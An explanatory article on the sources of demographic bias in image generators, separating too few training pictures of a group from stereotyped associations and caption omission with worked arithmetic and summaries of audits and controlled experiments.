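# Why image generators show demographic bias: too few pictures of a group, or stereotypes in the data?

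## What an image generator learns about groups of people from its training data

A text-to-image model, or image generator, turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, and the image tools in Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned pictures, most of them copied from the web, and the resulting models treat some groups of people differently from others. A survey of the research, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), lists several kinds of bias: models show some groups too rarely, show some mostly in particular roles or surroundings, and draw some less well, even producing bodies whose limbs and torso differ in skin colour. Under-representation can be large even in recent systems.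 *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared Google's Imagen 4 Fast with US census figures and found that the model fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share exceeded 5%.

The scarcity hypothesis is that image generators show demographic bias because their training data contain too few pictures of some groups, in number or as a share of the whole. The competing stereotype hypothesis is that the groups do appear, but with particular roles, traits and settings, and the model learns these associations. Supporters of the stereotype hypothesis often add that captions are a poor guide to how common things are, because people tend to mention what is unusual and omit what they take for granted (reporting bias). Adding pictures of a missing group would help if scarcity were the cause, but would mostly repeat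 the pattern if the new pictures carried the same stereotypes.

Suppose a generator draws White people more often than their share of the population for "a rich person", and less often than their share for "a poor person". *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for auditing image generators, uses this case to illustrate how it distinguishes a shortage of pictures from stereotypes in the data. If people who are not White were merely scarce in the training data, they should be underrepresented in both sets of pictures. Since they are overrepresented in the pictures of poor people, something has to connect them with poverty in particular.

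Luo and colleagues give no percentages for those two words, but other researchers have run similar tests. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) asked three 2022 systems (DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion) for portraits of people with various traits. "Poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men in all three, although Midjourney and Stable Diffusion otherwise leaned heavily towards light skin. This is weak evidence, because there were only twelve pictures per word and system. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) used more pictures, all from the model SDXL, and blended many portraits for each of 40 prompts into one composite face. Composites for a group of prompts that included "a homeless person" and "a welfare recipient" had darker skin than those for a white-collar group, which included "an elite" and "a trust-funder" along with doctors and lawyers.

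The pattern is not universal, though. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew White people in 70% of pictures for high-income jobs and 43% for low-income jobs, whereas the newer Flux-1 drew mostly White people for both. Having too few pictures of other groups would, by itself, produce roughly the result seen in Flux-1. Neither model showed a significant racial gap between favourable and unfavourable adjectives. The unfavourable adjectives included "poor" alongside words such as "ignorant", and pooling them may have hidden the effect of any single word, or that effect may have been small. Either way, the argument needs a more exact account of what "too few pictures" and "stereotype" mean, starting with how the models are trained.

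### How training works

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text that accompanied them on the web. According to Fraser and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's developers first trained it on 2.3 billion English pairs from LAION-5B, a public collection, then on smaller subsets chosen for high resolution and attractive appearance. The research version of DALL-E used 250 million pairs. At this scale, the captions are whatever a photographer, shop or newspaper happened to write, rather than text written for the model.

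Training then runs through these pairs one small batch at a time. A text encoder, often already trained on other web data, converts the caption into a long list of numbers. Captions with related meanings get similar numbers. In a diffusion model, the most common design, the training program adds random noise to the picture and feeds the noisy version and the caption's numbers to a second network, which estimates the noise. The program compares the estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. Newer models that use a related method, flow matching, learn a direction of change instead of the noise, but Smith and colleagues point out that bias enters them at the same places.

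To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the prompt as it used captions in training. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so each prompt has a distribution of possible pictures. Bias is a property of that distribution, so we can't judge it from one picture of a male boss, but finding men in 480 of 500 pictures would be good evidence of it.

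A network that removes noise as accurately as possible, on average across all its training pairs, also has to match how often different pictures go with a given caption. If nine in ten pictures with the caption "a boss" show a man, such a network will draw a man nine times in ten. It learns this from the frequencies in the training data, without a programmer writing a rule about what bosses look like.

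### Prompts that name a group and prompts that leave it open

A sentence can mention a nurse without mentioning the nurse's gender, race or age. A photographic portrait of a nurse can hardly do that, because the face has to have some skin colour and some apparent age. Fraser and colleagues describe the model as having to "fill in the blanks" with what it has learned. There are ways round the problem: some of their pictures showed a person facing away from the camera, a face behind an object, or purple skin. But even by the generous test that a single annotator saw no cue, at most 6% of any system's pictures left gender or skin colour open. (The prompts asked for photographic portraits, which discouraged evasion.)

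An unmarked prompt, such as "a nurse", mentions a person without stating their group. The group in the picture then comes from the model's distribution, which the training data influences even when the wording seems neutral. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked the January 2026 versions of two commercial generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, for "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", 400 times each. A face classifier labelled about 96% of the results White. Of the people Gemini generated, 94% looked like women, while 71% of GPT's looked like men. GPT's gender split also depended on the wording, with 99% men for "a human being" and 72.5% women for "someone".

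A named-group prompt, such as "a male nurse," specifies which group to draw. The model may draw a woman anyway, or it may draw a man but put the stereotype elsewhere in the picture. In examples from *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), prompts for a man of a stated nationality with his car produced a shiny new car for the American and broken-down cars for men of other nationalities. Counting the faces from each group would miss this stereotype, since every picture shows the man the prompt asked for.

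Unmarked prompts show how often a group appears in pictures of a concept, while named-group prompts show what the pictures look like given both the concept and the group. The arithmetic below is about unmarked prompts.

### Four meanings of "representation"

People who say a group lacks representation in the data may mean any of four quantities. These are easier to tell apart with an invented collection of 10,000 pictures, each showing one person from group A or group B.

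| Pictures | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All people | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20.0% |
| Caption mentions "boss" | 800 | 100 | 11.1% |
| Caption mentions "boss" and does not name the group | 720 | 45 | 5.9% |
| Caption mentions "cleaner" | 400 | 300 | 42.9% |

The *number of pictures* of B is 2,000, and B's *overall share* is 20%. The *association* between B and a concept is the percentage of B's pictures that have the concept divided by the percentage of A's that do. "Boss" is in the captions of 5% of B's pictures and 10% of A's, so its association with B is 0.5. "Cleaner" is in the captions of 15% of B's pictures and 5% of A's, so its association with B is 3. The *joint count* is the number of pictures that combine the group with the concept, which is 100 for B and "boss".

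These quantities can change separately. Doubling the whole collection doubles the number of pictures and the joint counts but leaves the shares and associations unchanged. Swapping the captions of 50 bosses and 50 cleaners within group B changes the associations and joint counts but not the group's share.

Most of the confusion comes from joint counts, such as the number of pictures that show B bosses. If B makes up 20% of 10,000 pictures and 5% of the B pictures show bosses, the joint count is 100. That count can be low because B is rare in the whole dataset or because bosses are rare among pictures of B, and only the first is scarcity of the group. A complaint about missing B bosses and a complaint about stereotypes may therefore be about the same 100 pictures.

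### Share, association and omission in one equation

Bayes' rule separates the causes. Write *c* for a concept such as "boss" and *u* for the event that the caption leaves the group unnamed. Among captions that mention the concept and leave out the group, the probability that the picture shows B is

P(B | c, u) = P(B) × P(c | B) × P(u | c, B) ÷ P(c, u)

and the expression for A has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels P(c, u), the only term that does not depend on the group, and leaves the odds of B against A:

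P(B | c, u) / P(A | c, u) = (P(B) / P(A)) × (P(c | B) / P(c | A)) × (P(u | c, B) / P(u | c, A))

The odds are the product of three ratios. The share ratio compares the groups' overall shares and measures scarcity, in the sense of a low share. The association ratio compares how often each group occurs with the concept and measures stereotype. The omission ratio compares how often captions omit each group and measures reporting bias.

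For "boss", the share ratio is 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25, and the association is 0.5. Captions don't name the group for 90% of A bosses (720 of 800) and 45% of B bosses (45 of 100), so the omission ratio is 0.5. Multiplying the three gives 0.0625, or one B boss for every sixteen A bosses among those whose captions don't name the group, which is the 5.9% in the table. B makes up a fifth of the people, a ninth of the bosses, and about a seventeenth of the bosses whose captions don't name the group.

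For "cleaner", the share ratio is again 0.25, because it depends only on the collection. The association is 3, however, so the odds rise to 0.75, which gives B a 42.9% share. B has the same share of unmarked cleaners if captions omit the group equally often for A and B. If captions omit it with the same imbalance as for bosses, B's share of unmarked cleaners drops to 27.3%, which is still above its overall 20%.

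This example works the same way as the rich-and-poor case. If B's low share were the only problem, B would make up 20% of the people for every word. A skew that changes from word to word must come from association or omission. Adding more B pictures with the same mix of captions does not remove it. Doubling them raises B to 11.1% of unmarked bosses but also to 60% of cleaners, and the ratio between B's odds for the two words stays the same.

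In audits of real models, the two kinds of skew appear together. Across 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports an average White share of 59.1%, ranging from 46.8% for social workers to 68.8% for judges. Low shares of other groups in the training data could explain the high average but not the variation between occupations, at least if the equation describes the model.

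The bare prompt "a person" is harder to interpret, because even an extreme default could come from either scarcity or reporting bias. Nearly anyone in a picture is a person, so the association is presumably close to one, and the result depends on a group's share of the pictures multiplied by how often captions leave the group unnamed. The 96% White faces that Balestri found could reflect a shortage of pictures of other people, but they could equally reflect captions that say "a Black woman" for a Black woman and just "a woman" for a White woman. Similar habits appear even in machine-written text. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that programs that describe photographs used words such as "African-American" for Black people and no corresponding word for White people.

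Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers are a real counterpart to the invented bosses. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the model's output with its training pictures. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones. They were also 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions did not mention gender, so the model seems to have reproduced the skew in those pictures rather than made it worse. In the equation, the odds went from 1 to 3 for all the training pictures to 1 to 9 for those with such captions, so captions must have left out the gender of women engineers about a third as often as that of men.

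The association ratio measures what is in the data, not how it got there, so it cannot show by itself that a stereotype is the cause. If B holds few of the top jobs in a country, accurate photographs of that country's offices will give a ratio below one. The ratio will also be below one if picture editors prefer A for stories about success. Telling these causes apart requires outside figures on who does which job.

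### Assumptions behind the equation

The equation describes a collection of captioned pictures exactly, but using it to predict a model's behavior requires two assumptions, neither of which holds perfectly.

A model may reproduce the proportions in its training data, so that if group B makes up 5.9% of the bosses in the training pictures, it also makes up 5.9% of the bosses in the generated ones. Smith and colleagues instead describe a tendency called amplification, in which the model exaggerates the skew in its data by generating the most probable group too often and the others too rarely. Amplification would push group B's share below 5.9%, and counting the training pictures could not reveal this beforehand. The text encoder also brings associations from its own training data, which an audit of the pictures alone will not show.

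The other assumption, that prompts read like captions that don't name a group, is often wrong. Audit prompts are short and bare, whereas captions mention clothes, places and activities, which may hint at a group without naming it. Captions may also use a word from the prompt in a different sense. Seshadri and colleagues found that training captions containing "president" referred to the heads of a business association and a basketball operation, among others, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" produced what looked like national leaders, often American ones. Counting every caption that contains "president" would therefore give the wrong prediction for that prompt, even if the model fitted its data perfectly.

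The equation uses only ratios, so it omits absolute numbers. A collection a thousand times larger would have 45,000 unmarked B bosses instead of 45, and every factor would be the same. Yet a model trained on 45,000 examples has far more information about how to draw such a person than one trained on 45. The equation also ignores picture quality, counting a blurred thumbnail as much as a studio portrait. Scarcity can therefore make a generator draw members of group B badly even if the odds of drawing them are right. Smith and colleagues describe one way this could happen, through the compression that models such as Stable Diffusion use to reduce computation. The compressor best preserves what is common in its training data, so it may discard finer details of less common faces and skin tones, which the later stages cannot restore.

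## The case that too few pictures of a group cause the bias

FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr, is one of the most common training sets for face generators. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to label a random 1,000 of these faces, and 69% were labeled White, 4% Black and 27% neither. A program trained on FFHQ therefore gets about seventeen White faces for every Black one. According to the scarcity hypothesis, that ratio is enough to explain why such a program seldom draws Black people. It may also explain why the program draws them badly, even if no picture in the collection carries a stereotype.

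### How scarcity could cause bias

A well-fitted model reproduces the proportions in its data, so a group that appears in 4% of the training pictures will appear in about 4% of the output, whatever its share of the real population.

*Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) works this out for an idealised case with two groups, A and B, each a bell-shaped cloud of possible pictures. Suppose B makes up a proportion *p* of the real population and *q* of the training pictures. A standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the total variation distance (TV), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Between the real mix and the training mix it is

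TV(real, training) = |p − q| × TV(A, B)

A generator also has an estimation error, because it learned from a limited number of pictures. That error shrinks as the collection grows, but the gap in the equation does not. If B is 20% of the population and 4% of the pictures, and the two groups' pictures never look alike, the distance stays at 0.16 with ten thousand pictures or ten billion. (The paper proves a slightly looser bound by the same reasoning.)

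Having too few pictures of a group causes a different problem. If a training batch of 100 pictures contains four of group B, most of the adjustment to the network fits it to the other 96. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) examined the effects inside diffusion models by training one on equal numbers of ten kinds of small picture, and another on a version in which airplanes outnumbered trucks a hundred to one. The network in these models compresses each picture in a narrow middle layer, where pictures of the same kind usually end up close together. In the balanced model, the ten kinds formed moderately separate clusters. In the unbalanced model, the rare kinds overlapped heavily with the common ones, and the generated pictures of rare kinds were less varied and included features of common kinds.

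Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the imbalance adds to this overlap, beyond the effect of the low count, because the common classes dominate the adjustments made to the model in training. Their maps of the clusters flatten many dimensions into two, which can distort distances. But adding a training penalty that pushes the classes apart improved the images of rare classes, both for objects and for a five-class set of celebrity faces. This makes it more plausible that the overlap is part of the reason rare classes come out worse.

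What a generator learns from common classes can also help it draw rare ones. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes a method that produced varied, recognisable pictures of classes with only five or six training examples, because the network could reuse what it had learned from larger classes. Faces of different groups share nearly all their structure, so a generator trained on few Black faces can learn much about eyes, mouths and lighting from other faces. But it may also give Black faces features typical of other groups, such as their hair texture or skin tone.

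### A controlled experiment with Black and White faces

It is hard to separate scarcity from stereotypes by auditing commercial generators, because outsiders don't control the training data and the captions in it influence how a generator responds to every prompt. Maluleke and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own generators on pictures of faces without captions. They used StyleGAN2-ADA, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an older design in which one network generates pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve as they compete. Their generators took no prompts, so there was no concept to associate with a group and no caption to leave the group out, and only the share ratio remains in the previous section's equation.

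The researchers drew three sets of 12,000 faces from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face photographs with race labels. One set was 80% Black and 20% White, one was half and half, and one was 20% Black and 80% White. The researchers trained a model on each set and also examined a model trained on FFHQ. Online workers then labelled the apparent race of 1,000 faces from each model, with three workers per picture.

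In all four cases, the training share lay within the 95% confidence interval for the generated faces. The model trained on 20% Black faces generated about 20% Black faces, and the model trained on 80% generated about 80%. With 1,000 pictures, the interval extends about three percentage points either way, so the experiment rules out strong amplification but not slight amplification. The labels are also imperfect, since the workers agreed with FairFace's labels 76% of the time in a test on real photographs, although Black and White were the two categories they confused least. Even so, this is good evidence that a low share in the data is enough to produce a low share in the output.

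The shares held only when the researchers sampled from the models without truncation, a common adjustment. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a face, and truncation pulls those numbers towards their average, which gives cleaner but less varied pictures. At level 1 there is no pull, and at level 0 every face is the same average face. For the FFHQ model, truncation at level 0.5 reduced the share of Black faces in the output from 4% to 0%.

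Truncation reduces the share of whichever group is rare, whether or not that group is Black. Maluleke and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label 10,000 faces at each of eleven truncation levels, and found that truncating the model trained on 80% Black faces made its output even more heavily Black. This strengthens the case for scarcity, because it shows how a group with a small share of the data can disappear from a product's output. Developers also have a reason to truncate, because raters preferred faces at level 0.5 to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons. Diffusion models have a comparable setting, called guidance, which also reduces variety, but Maluleke and colleagues left open how it affects racial balance.

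### Which faces looked most real

The same experiment tested whether generated faces look worse for groups with fewer training pictures. Raters saw pairs of faces and chose the one more likely to be fake. Maluleke and colleagues used 54,000 comparisons to rank 3,000 faces generated by the three FairFace models. They then checked which training set the top-ranked faces of each race came from, correcting for how many faces of that race each set was expected to produce. If the racial mix of the training set made no difference, each set would supply about a third of the top-ranked faces of each race.

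| Top-ranked faces | From the set where the group was 80% | From the set where it was 50% | From the set where it was 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White, top 10 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| White, top 50 | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| White, top 500 | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Black, top 10 | 49% | 23% | 28% |
| Black, top 50 | 45% | 37% | 17% |
| Black, top 500 | 35% | 33% | 32% |

The best faces of each race came mostly from the model trained on the most faces of that race, as the scarcity hypothesis would suggest. But the effect was limited to the top of the ranking. Ten faces are a very small sample, and the training mix hardly mattered among the best 500. (In their introduction, the researchers describe the quality of Black faces as constant, which fits the top 500 but not the top 50.) Every training set also had 12,000 faces in total, so a group's share rose with its number, and the result can't show whether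 the number or the share mattered.

Scarcity does not explain why raters ranked White faces higher overall, whichever model produced them. If only the amount of data mattered, Black faces from the model trained mostly on Black faces should look as real as White faces from the model trained mostly on White faces. In direct comparisons, raters preferred faces from the mostly White model to faces from the mostly Black model 53.9% of the time. FID, an automatic score for how far generated pictures are from real ones, was almost the same for both models (5.60 and 5.68, where lower is better).

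To check whether the generators were responsible, Maluleke and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,700 pairs of real photographs. Raters preferred the White face there too, 55.2% of the time (±2.3 points), so at least some of the preference must come from the photographs or the raters. FairFace's photographs of Black people may be technically worse, perhaps because of the cameras, or the raters may have favoured faces of their own race. The researchers couldn't test the second explanation because they did not know the raters' race. More pictures of the same kind would not remove either cause.

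### Whether diffusion models also keep the shares

The leading image generators have since moved away from GANs, so the 2022 experiment applies less directly to them. The first attempt to repeat it with diffusion models contradicted its result. Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, trained a diffusion model on 28,760 FairFace faces, of which 57.5% were White, and found that 66% of its output was White. They then trained diffusion models and GANs on racially balanced sets of 300 to 10,000 faces. The GANs' output was roughly balanced at every size, while the diffusion models produced too many White faces, most markedly at 5,000 and 10,000. Because the training sets were balanced, a shortage of pictures of one group cannot explain this bias.

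*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller shifts in diffusion models trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. The models generated faces without prompts or guidance, and the same classifier labelled the real and generated faces. For clear-cut attributes, such as being male or wearing eyeglasses, the shares among 10,000 generated faces differed from the real ones by as little as 0.71 percentage points on average. For attributes that vary by degree, such as looking young or smiling, the average difference was at least 3.25 points. Zhang and colleagues link this larger difference to the classifier. Many faces lie close to its dividing line between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in the pictures moves many of them across it.

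The disagreement most likely arises because Perera and Patel's diffusion models had not learned their data well. With 10,000 balanced faces, their diffusion model had FID scores of 96.6 for White faces and 88.7 for Black faces, compared with 18.0 and 17.0 for the GAN. There is little reason to expect a model that fits its data so poorly to reproduce the share of each group in it. Zhang and colleagues also found larger shifts in a small diffusion model than in a large one. A well-trained diffusion model therefore probably keeps the shares in its data when nothing else interferes. However, CelebA's labels cover gender but not race, and whether the same holds for race has not been tested as well.

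If the mix of training data determines whom a model draws by default, models trained on different data should favour different groups. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that most of the models it audited over-produced White faces when the prompt named no group, but Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, drew about 90% Asian faces. A training set with many Asian faces would explain that, but so would deliberate choices by the developer. Models from the same region also often differed more from each other than the regions did, so a model's origin is a poor guide to its default.

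### How much the number of pictures matters

The best general evidence that rarity reduces quality comes from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They tested 34 models, including 24 image generators, on 4,029 concepts, such as animals, objects and places. For each concept they counted the training examples in which both the picture and the caption matched it. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of that count:

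performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of pictures)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between models and tasks, but whatever their values, going from 100 pictures to 1,000 brings as much improvement as going from 100,000 to a million. A concept with few pictures is therefore at a disadvantage, and each equal step towards catching up takes ten times as many pictures as the last.

The trend was weaker for image generators than for models that recognise pictures. The main measure for generators was an automatic score of how attractive a picture looks, and human ratings taken from an earlier benchmark did not follow the trend consistently. Udandarao and colleagues therefore ran a small test with 360 public figures whose names appeared in the captions of a training collection. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated a headshot of each, and six participants compared the headshots with reference photographs.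 The likeness improved with the logarithm of the number of captions containing the name. This result at least concerns faces, but the panel was small, and famous people may also have clearer or more consistent photographs online.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimate that an image generator needs roughly 200 to 600 training pictures of a person or art style to imitate it recognisably. They collected sets of 400 names or styles with very different counts in the training data, generated 1,000 pictures for each, and measured how closely these resembled the real ones. They then used an algorithm to find the count at which resemblance jumped. Training new models with different numbers of pictures of the same person was too expensive, so they compared different people instead, which assumes that those people are equally easy to learn.

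This threshold does not carry over directly to demographic groups, because a group is far more varied than one person. But groups also appear in far more pictures, and even 1% of a billion pictures is ten million. On the logarithmic curve, FFHQ's 4% and 69% are only a little more than one tenfold step apart. If the curve holds for groups, having few pictures should do modest harm to large groups in web-scale collections and much more harm to small groups that seldom appear online.

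A model can fail to draw things that are very rare in its training data. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that a standard diffusion model, trained on a deliberately unbalanced collection, did not produce pictures related to "pretzel" or "orange" even when given those labels. These are objects, not people, but users describe a similar failure when they name a group and the generator draws someone from outside it.

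### Quality by group in finished generators

Direct comparisons of image quality between groups support the scarcity explanation less than the work on concepts might suggest. *Limitations of Face Image Generation* had participants rate faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a related fine-tuned model on a five-point scale. The prompts used names typical of East Asian, Black, Indian and White people. White faces ranked first in one of the three sets of pictures, third in another and last in the remaining one, and no two groups in the same set differed by more than 0.21 points. The researchers' summary that majority groups received higher ratings fits only one set. They also removed inconsistent pictures from one set by hand before the ratings, which may have hidden some failures.

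Low variety among a group's generated faces is a better sign that a model has learned too little about the group than the quality of any single face. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* compared faces within each group, using a face-recognition network that gives similar faces a score closer to 1. Darker-skinned faces resembled each other more in all three models it tested. In Imagen 4 Fast, faces in the darkest skin-tone band had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for the next band, but the darkest band had only 40 faces. In Flux Schnell, the darkest faces scored 0.342 and the lightest 0.251.

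A model trained on few dark-skinned faces would produce this pattern, but so would one trained on many pictures of a narrow type, so low variety alone doesn't show whether scarcity or stereotype is the cause. A result from Stable Diffusion 3.5 favours scarcity. The model drew White people less often than US census figures would imply, and its White faces also varied less than its Asian ones by the audit's measure. We would expect this if faces vary less when a group is rare in the training data, whatever its race. However, how often a model draws a group is only an indirect sign of how often the group appeared in training.

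*Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias* tested automatic measures of image quality on generated pictures of people in ten professions and found that the measures themselves can favour some groups, more so by race than by gender. The problem is worse with poor pictures, because the network behind a measure may group a badly drawn woman firefighter with the men. A difference in FID between two groups may therefore come partly from the measure, including in Perera and Patel's scores.

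### What the hypothesis predicts

If scarcity is the main cause of bias, a group should have the same deficit for every unmarked prompt, as group B would in the invented collection if its low share were the only problem. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* found a deficit of Black people in all three models and for jobs, places and surnames, which looks roughly like this pattern. But *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found that emotion words changed which groups the models drew, which would not happen if each group's deficit were constant.

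If too few pictures cause the bias, images of a group that is rare in the training data should show repeated faces, features taken from other groups, and mistakes in skin or hair. These flaws should be as common for flattering prompts as for unflattering ones. A model trained mostly on people who aren't White should also produce worse images of White faces.

When a prompt names a group, having a small share of the training pictures leads to different results than having very few pictures. If the group is a small share of a huge collection, the model should draw it correctly, because it had plenty of examples to learn from. If the collection has very few pictures of the group, the model should fail, either drawing someone from the majority or repeating the same few faces. So if a generator draws a group well on request but otherwise leaves it out, the group's share of the training pictures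 may have been too small, but the model had enough pictures to learn from.

If too few pictures cause the bias, adding more should repair it. FFHQ's 4% is about 2,800 Black faces, and adding 14,000 more would raise their share to 20%. A generator that keeps the shares in its data would then draw a Black face a fifth of the time. Quality should improve as well, although the logarithmic curve implies that each further gain would take more pictures than the last. The new pictures would not have to show people in unusual roles or settings. They could be a random sample of existing pictures of the group, because on this view the only problem with those pictures is that there are too few of them.

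## The case that the pictures teach stereotypes

A random sample of existing pictures of a group shows its members in the settings that photographers and picture editors have usually chosen. If pictures of Middle Eastern men often come with captions about war and crime, adding another million pictures from the same websites will add more of those captions.

Researchers first argued for the stereotype hypothesis using only generated pictures. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* examined 100 faces that an early version of Stable Diffusion generated for each of ten descriptions and ten occupations, none of which named a demographic group. "A person cleaning" produced only faces with stereotypically feminine features, while "a thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces. An automatic classifier labelled all of the flight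 attendants women and 99% of the software developers White, compared with 56% in the US workforce. A shortage of pictures of women might explain why the software developers looked almost exclusively male, but it would also make women rarer among the flight attendants.

Comparing the generated pictures with the workforce doesn't show whether the training pictures already had this skew or the model exaggerated a smaller one. Answering that requires counting who appears in the training pictures and which words accompany them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this for a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

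### How a word acquires a typical face

A well-fitted generator reproduces how often each kind of face goes with a caption, and it learns this mainly from the noisiest training pictures. The caption adds little when the face is still visible, but a very noisy picture could be of almost anyone, so the best estimate of the original depends mostly on the caption. If most training pictures with "thief" in the caption show men, that estimate is a blend in which men's features dominate. Generation starts from pure noise, where these blends matter most, and small random differences then push each picture towards one kind of face.

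This process links the word and the face no matter why they appear together. A caption with "thief" may accompany a police photograph, a detective at a press conference or an actor playing a thief, and all three strengthen the link. A link can also form indirectly. Girrbach and colleagues point out that if two words often occur together, and one of them often accompanies pictures of men, the other may become linked to men too.

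The text encoder is another way in. Suppose its numbers for "a nurse" lie close to those for "a woman nurse". Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, proved that the two prompts must then produce similar pictures. In terms of the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of pictures,

TV(nurse, woman nurse) ≤ L × √T × d

Here *d* is the distance between the two prompts' numbers, *L* limits how sharply the network's output can change when those numbers change, and *T* is the length of the noise-removal process. The bound is only useful if *d* is extremely small, so the researchers also trained a diffusion model from scratch on gender-balanced pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, using an encoder that placed "nurse" nearer to "woman" and "philosopher" nearer to "man". Most of the model's nurses were women and most of its philosophers were men,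 while its pictures of "a person" split about evenly. An encoder can therefore pass a stereotype on to the output even if the training pictures are balanced.

### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M came without a record of who appears in its pictures, so Girrbach and colleagues first ran a program that finds people and draws a box round each one. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, in which even apparent gender is hard to recognise, and were left with 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. One person checked 200 pictures and found that the boxes were all correct in 82.5% of them. In 10% the program had boxed something other than a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

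For gender, three AI models that can interpret pictures each labelled three million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers took 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed (two out of three was sometimes enough for "mixed") and used most of them to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole collection. This classifier matched the models' labels on 97.2% of test boxes, and human labels in two other collections 95% and 90% of the time.

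Labeling race took an extra step. The researchers searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, and took a million boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box only if the labels from all three models matched the group indicated by the caption. This left 33.5% of the boxes in the Black category and 2.7% in the Latino category. A classifier trained on these examples labeled about 87% of test boxes correctly.

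That figure overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the test contained only examples on which the models had already agreed. Two people also labelled 648 pictures chosen to cover all the groups. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. For race, it was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 on average between a person and the classifier. The classifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, which is only moderately well. Most disagreements were over whether to label someone White, Latino or Middle Eastern, or whether to label them East Asian or Southeast Asian. For gender, the classifier and the people never confused men with women, and disagreed only about which pictures were unclear or mixed.

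The counts by gender are therefore good evidence, while those by race are rougher. The race labels may also depend partly on the surroundings. The classifier learned the category "Middle Eastern" from pictures whose captions mentioned Middle Eastern countries or peoples, so it may partly recognise the category by clothes and settings common in those pictures. The researchers noticed that it sometimes relied on clothing to label gender when most of the person was hidden. If it does the same for race, some of the associations between groups and settings come from the labelling.

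### Who appears, and with which words

Men appear in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear. White people appear in about 28%, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier could not tell the person's race in more than half the boxes, and this happened more often for White people than for others, so their true share is probably higher. Some groups are scarce in this collection, and the imbalance is much larger by race than by gender.

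To measure association, Girrbach and colleagues collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud", "arrest" and "terrorist". They left out people whose gender or race was unclear and compared each group's share of the remaining pictures with its share of the whole collection.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---:|
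| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% roughly triples a share, so a group that made up 4% of the people overall would make up about 12% of the people in these pictures. Comparing each group with its own overall share removes the effect of scarcity and leaves only association. Dividing one group's change by another's gives the association ratio from the equation in the first section. The ratio is 3.06 ÷ 0.78, or about 3.9, for Middle Eastern people relative to White people, and about 1.9 for Black people relative to White people.

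East Asian people are a smaller group in the collection than Black people, but their share falls with crime words, by the same proportion as White people's, while Black people's share rises. If a group's size determined how the data portray it, the shares of these two small groups would move in the same direction.

The list of crime words is broad, though, and includes "battery" and "warrant", which have other common meanings. The person in a picture captioned "arrest" may also be the police officer. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how often the web portrays someone as a criminal, but they better reflect what a generator could learn, since training does not separate the officer from the suspect either.

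The tone of the captions follows a similar order. A program that scores words as positive or negative rated 40% of captions for Middle Eastern people as negative, the highest share of any racial group. It rated 33% of captions for men as negative, compared with 21% for women. But a hate-speech detector gave captions for women higher scores than captions for men, often because of sexual content, so having fewer negative captions does not mean women are described without stereotypes.

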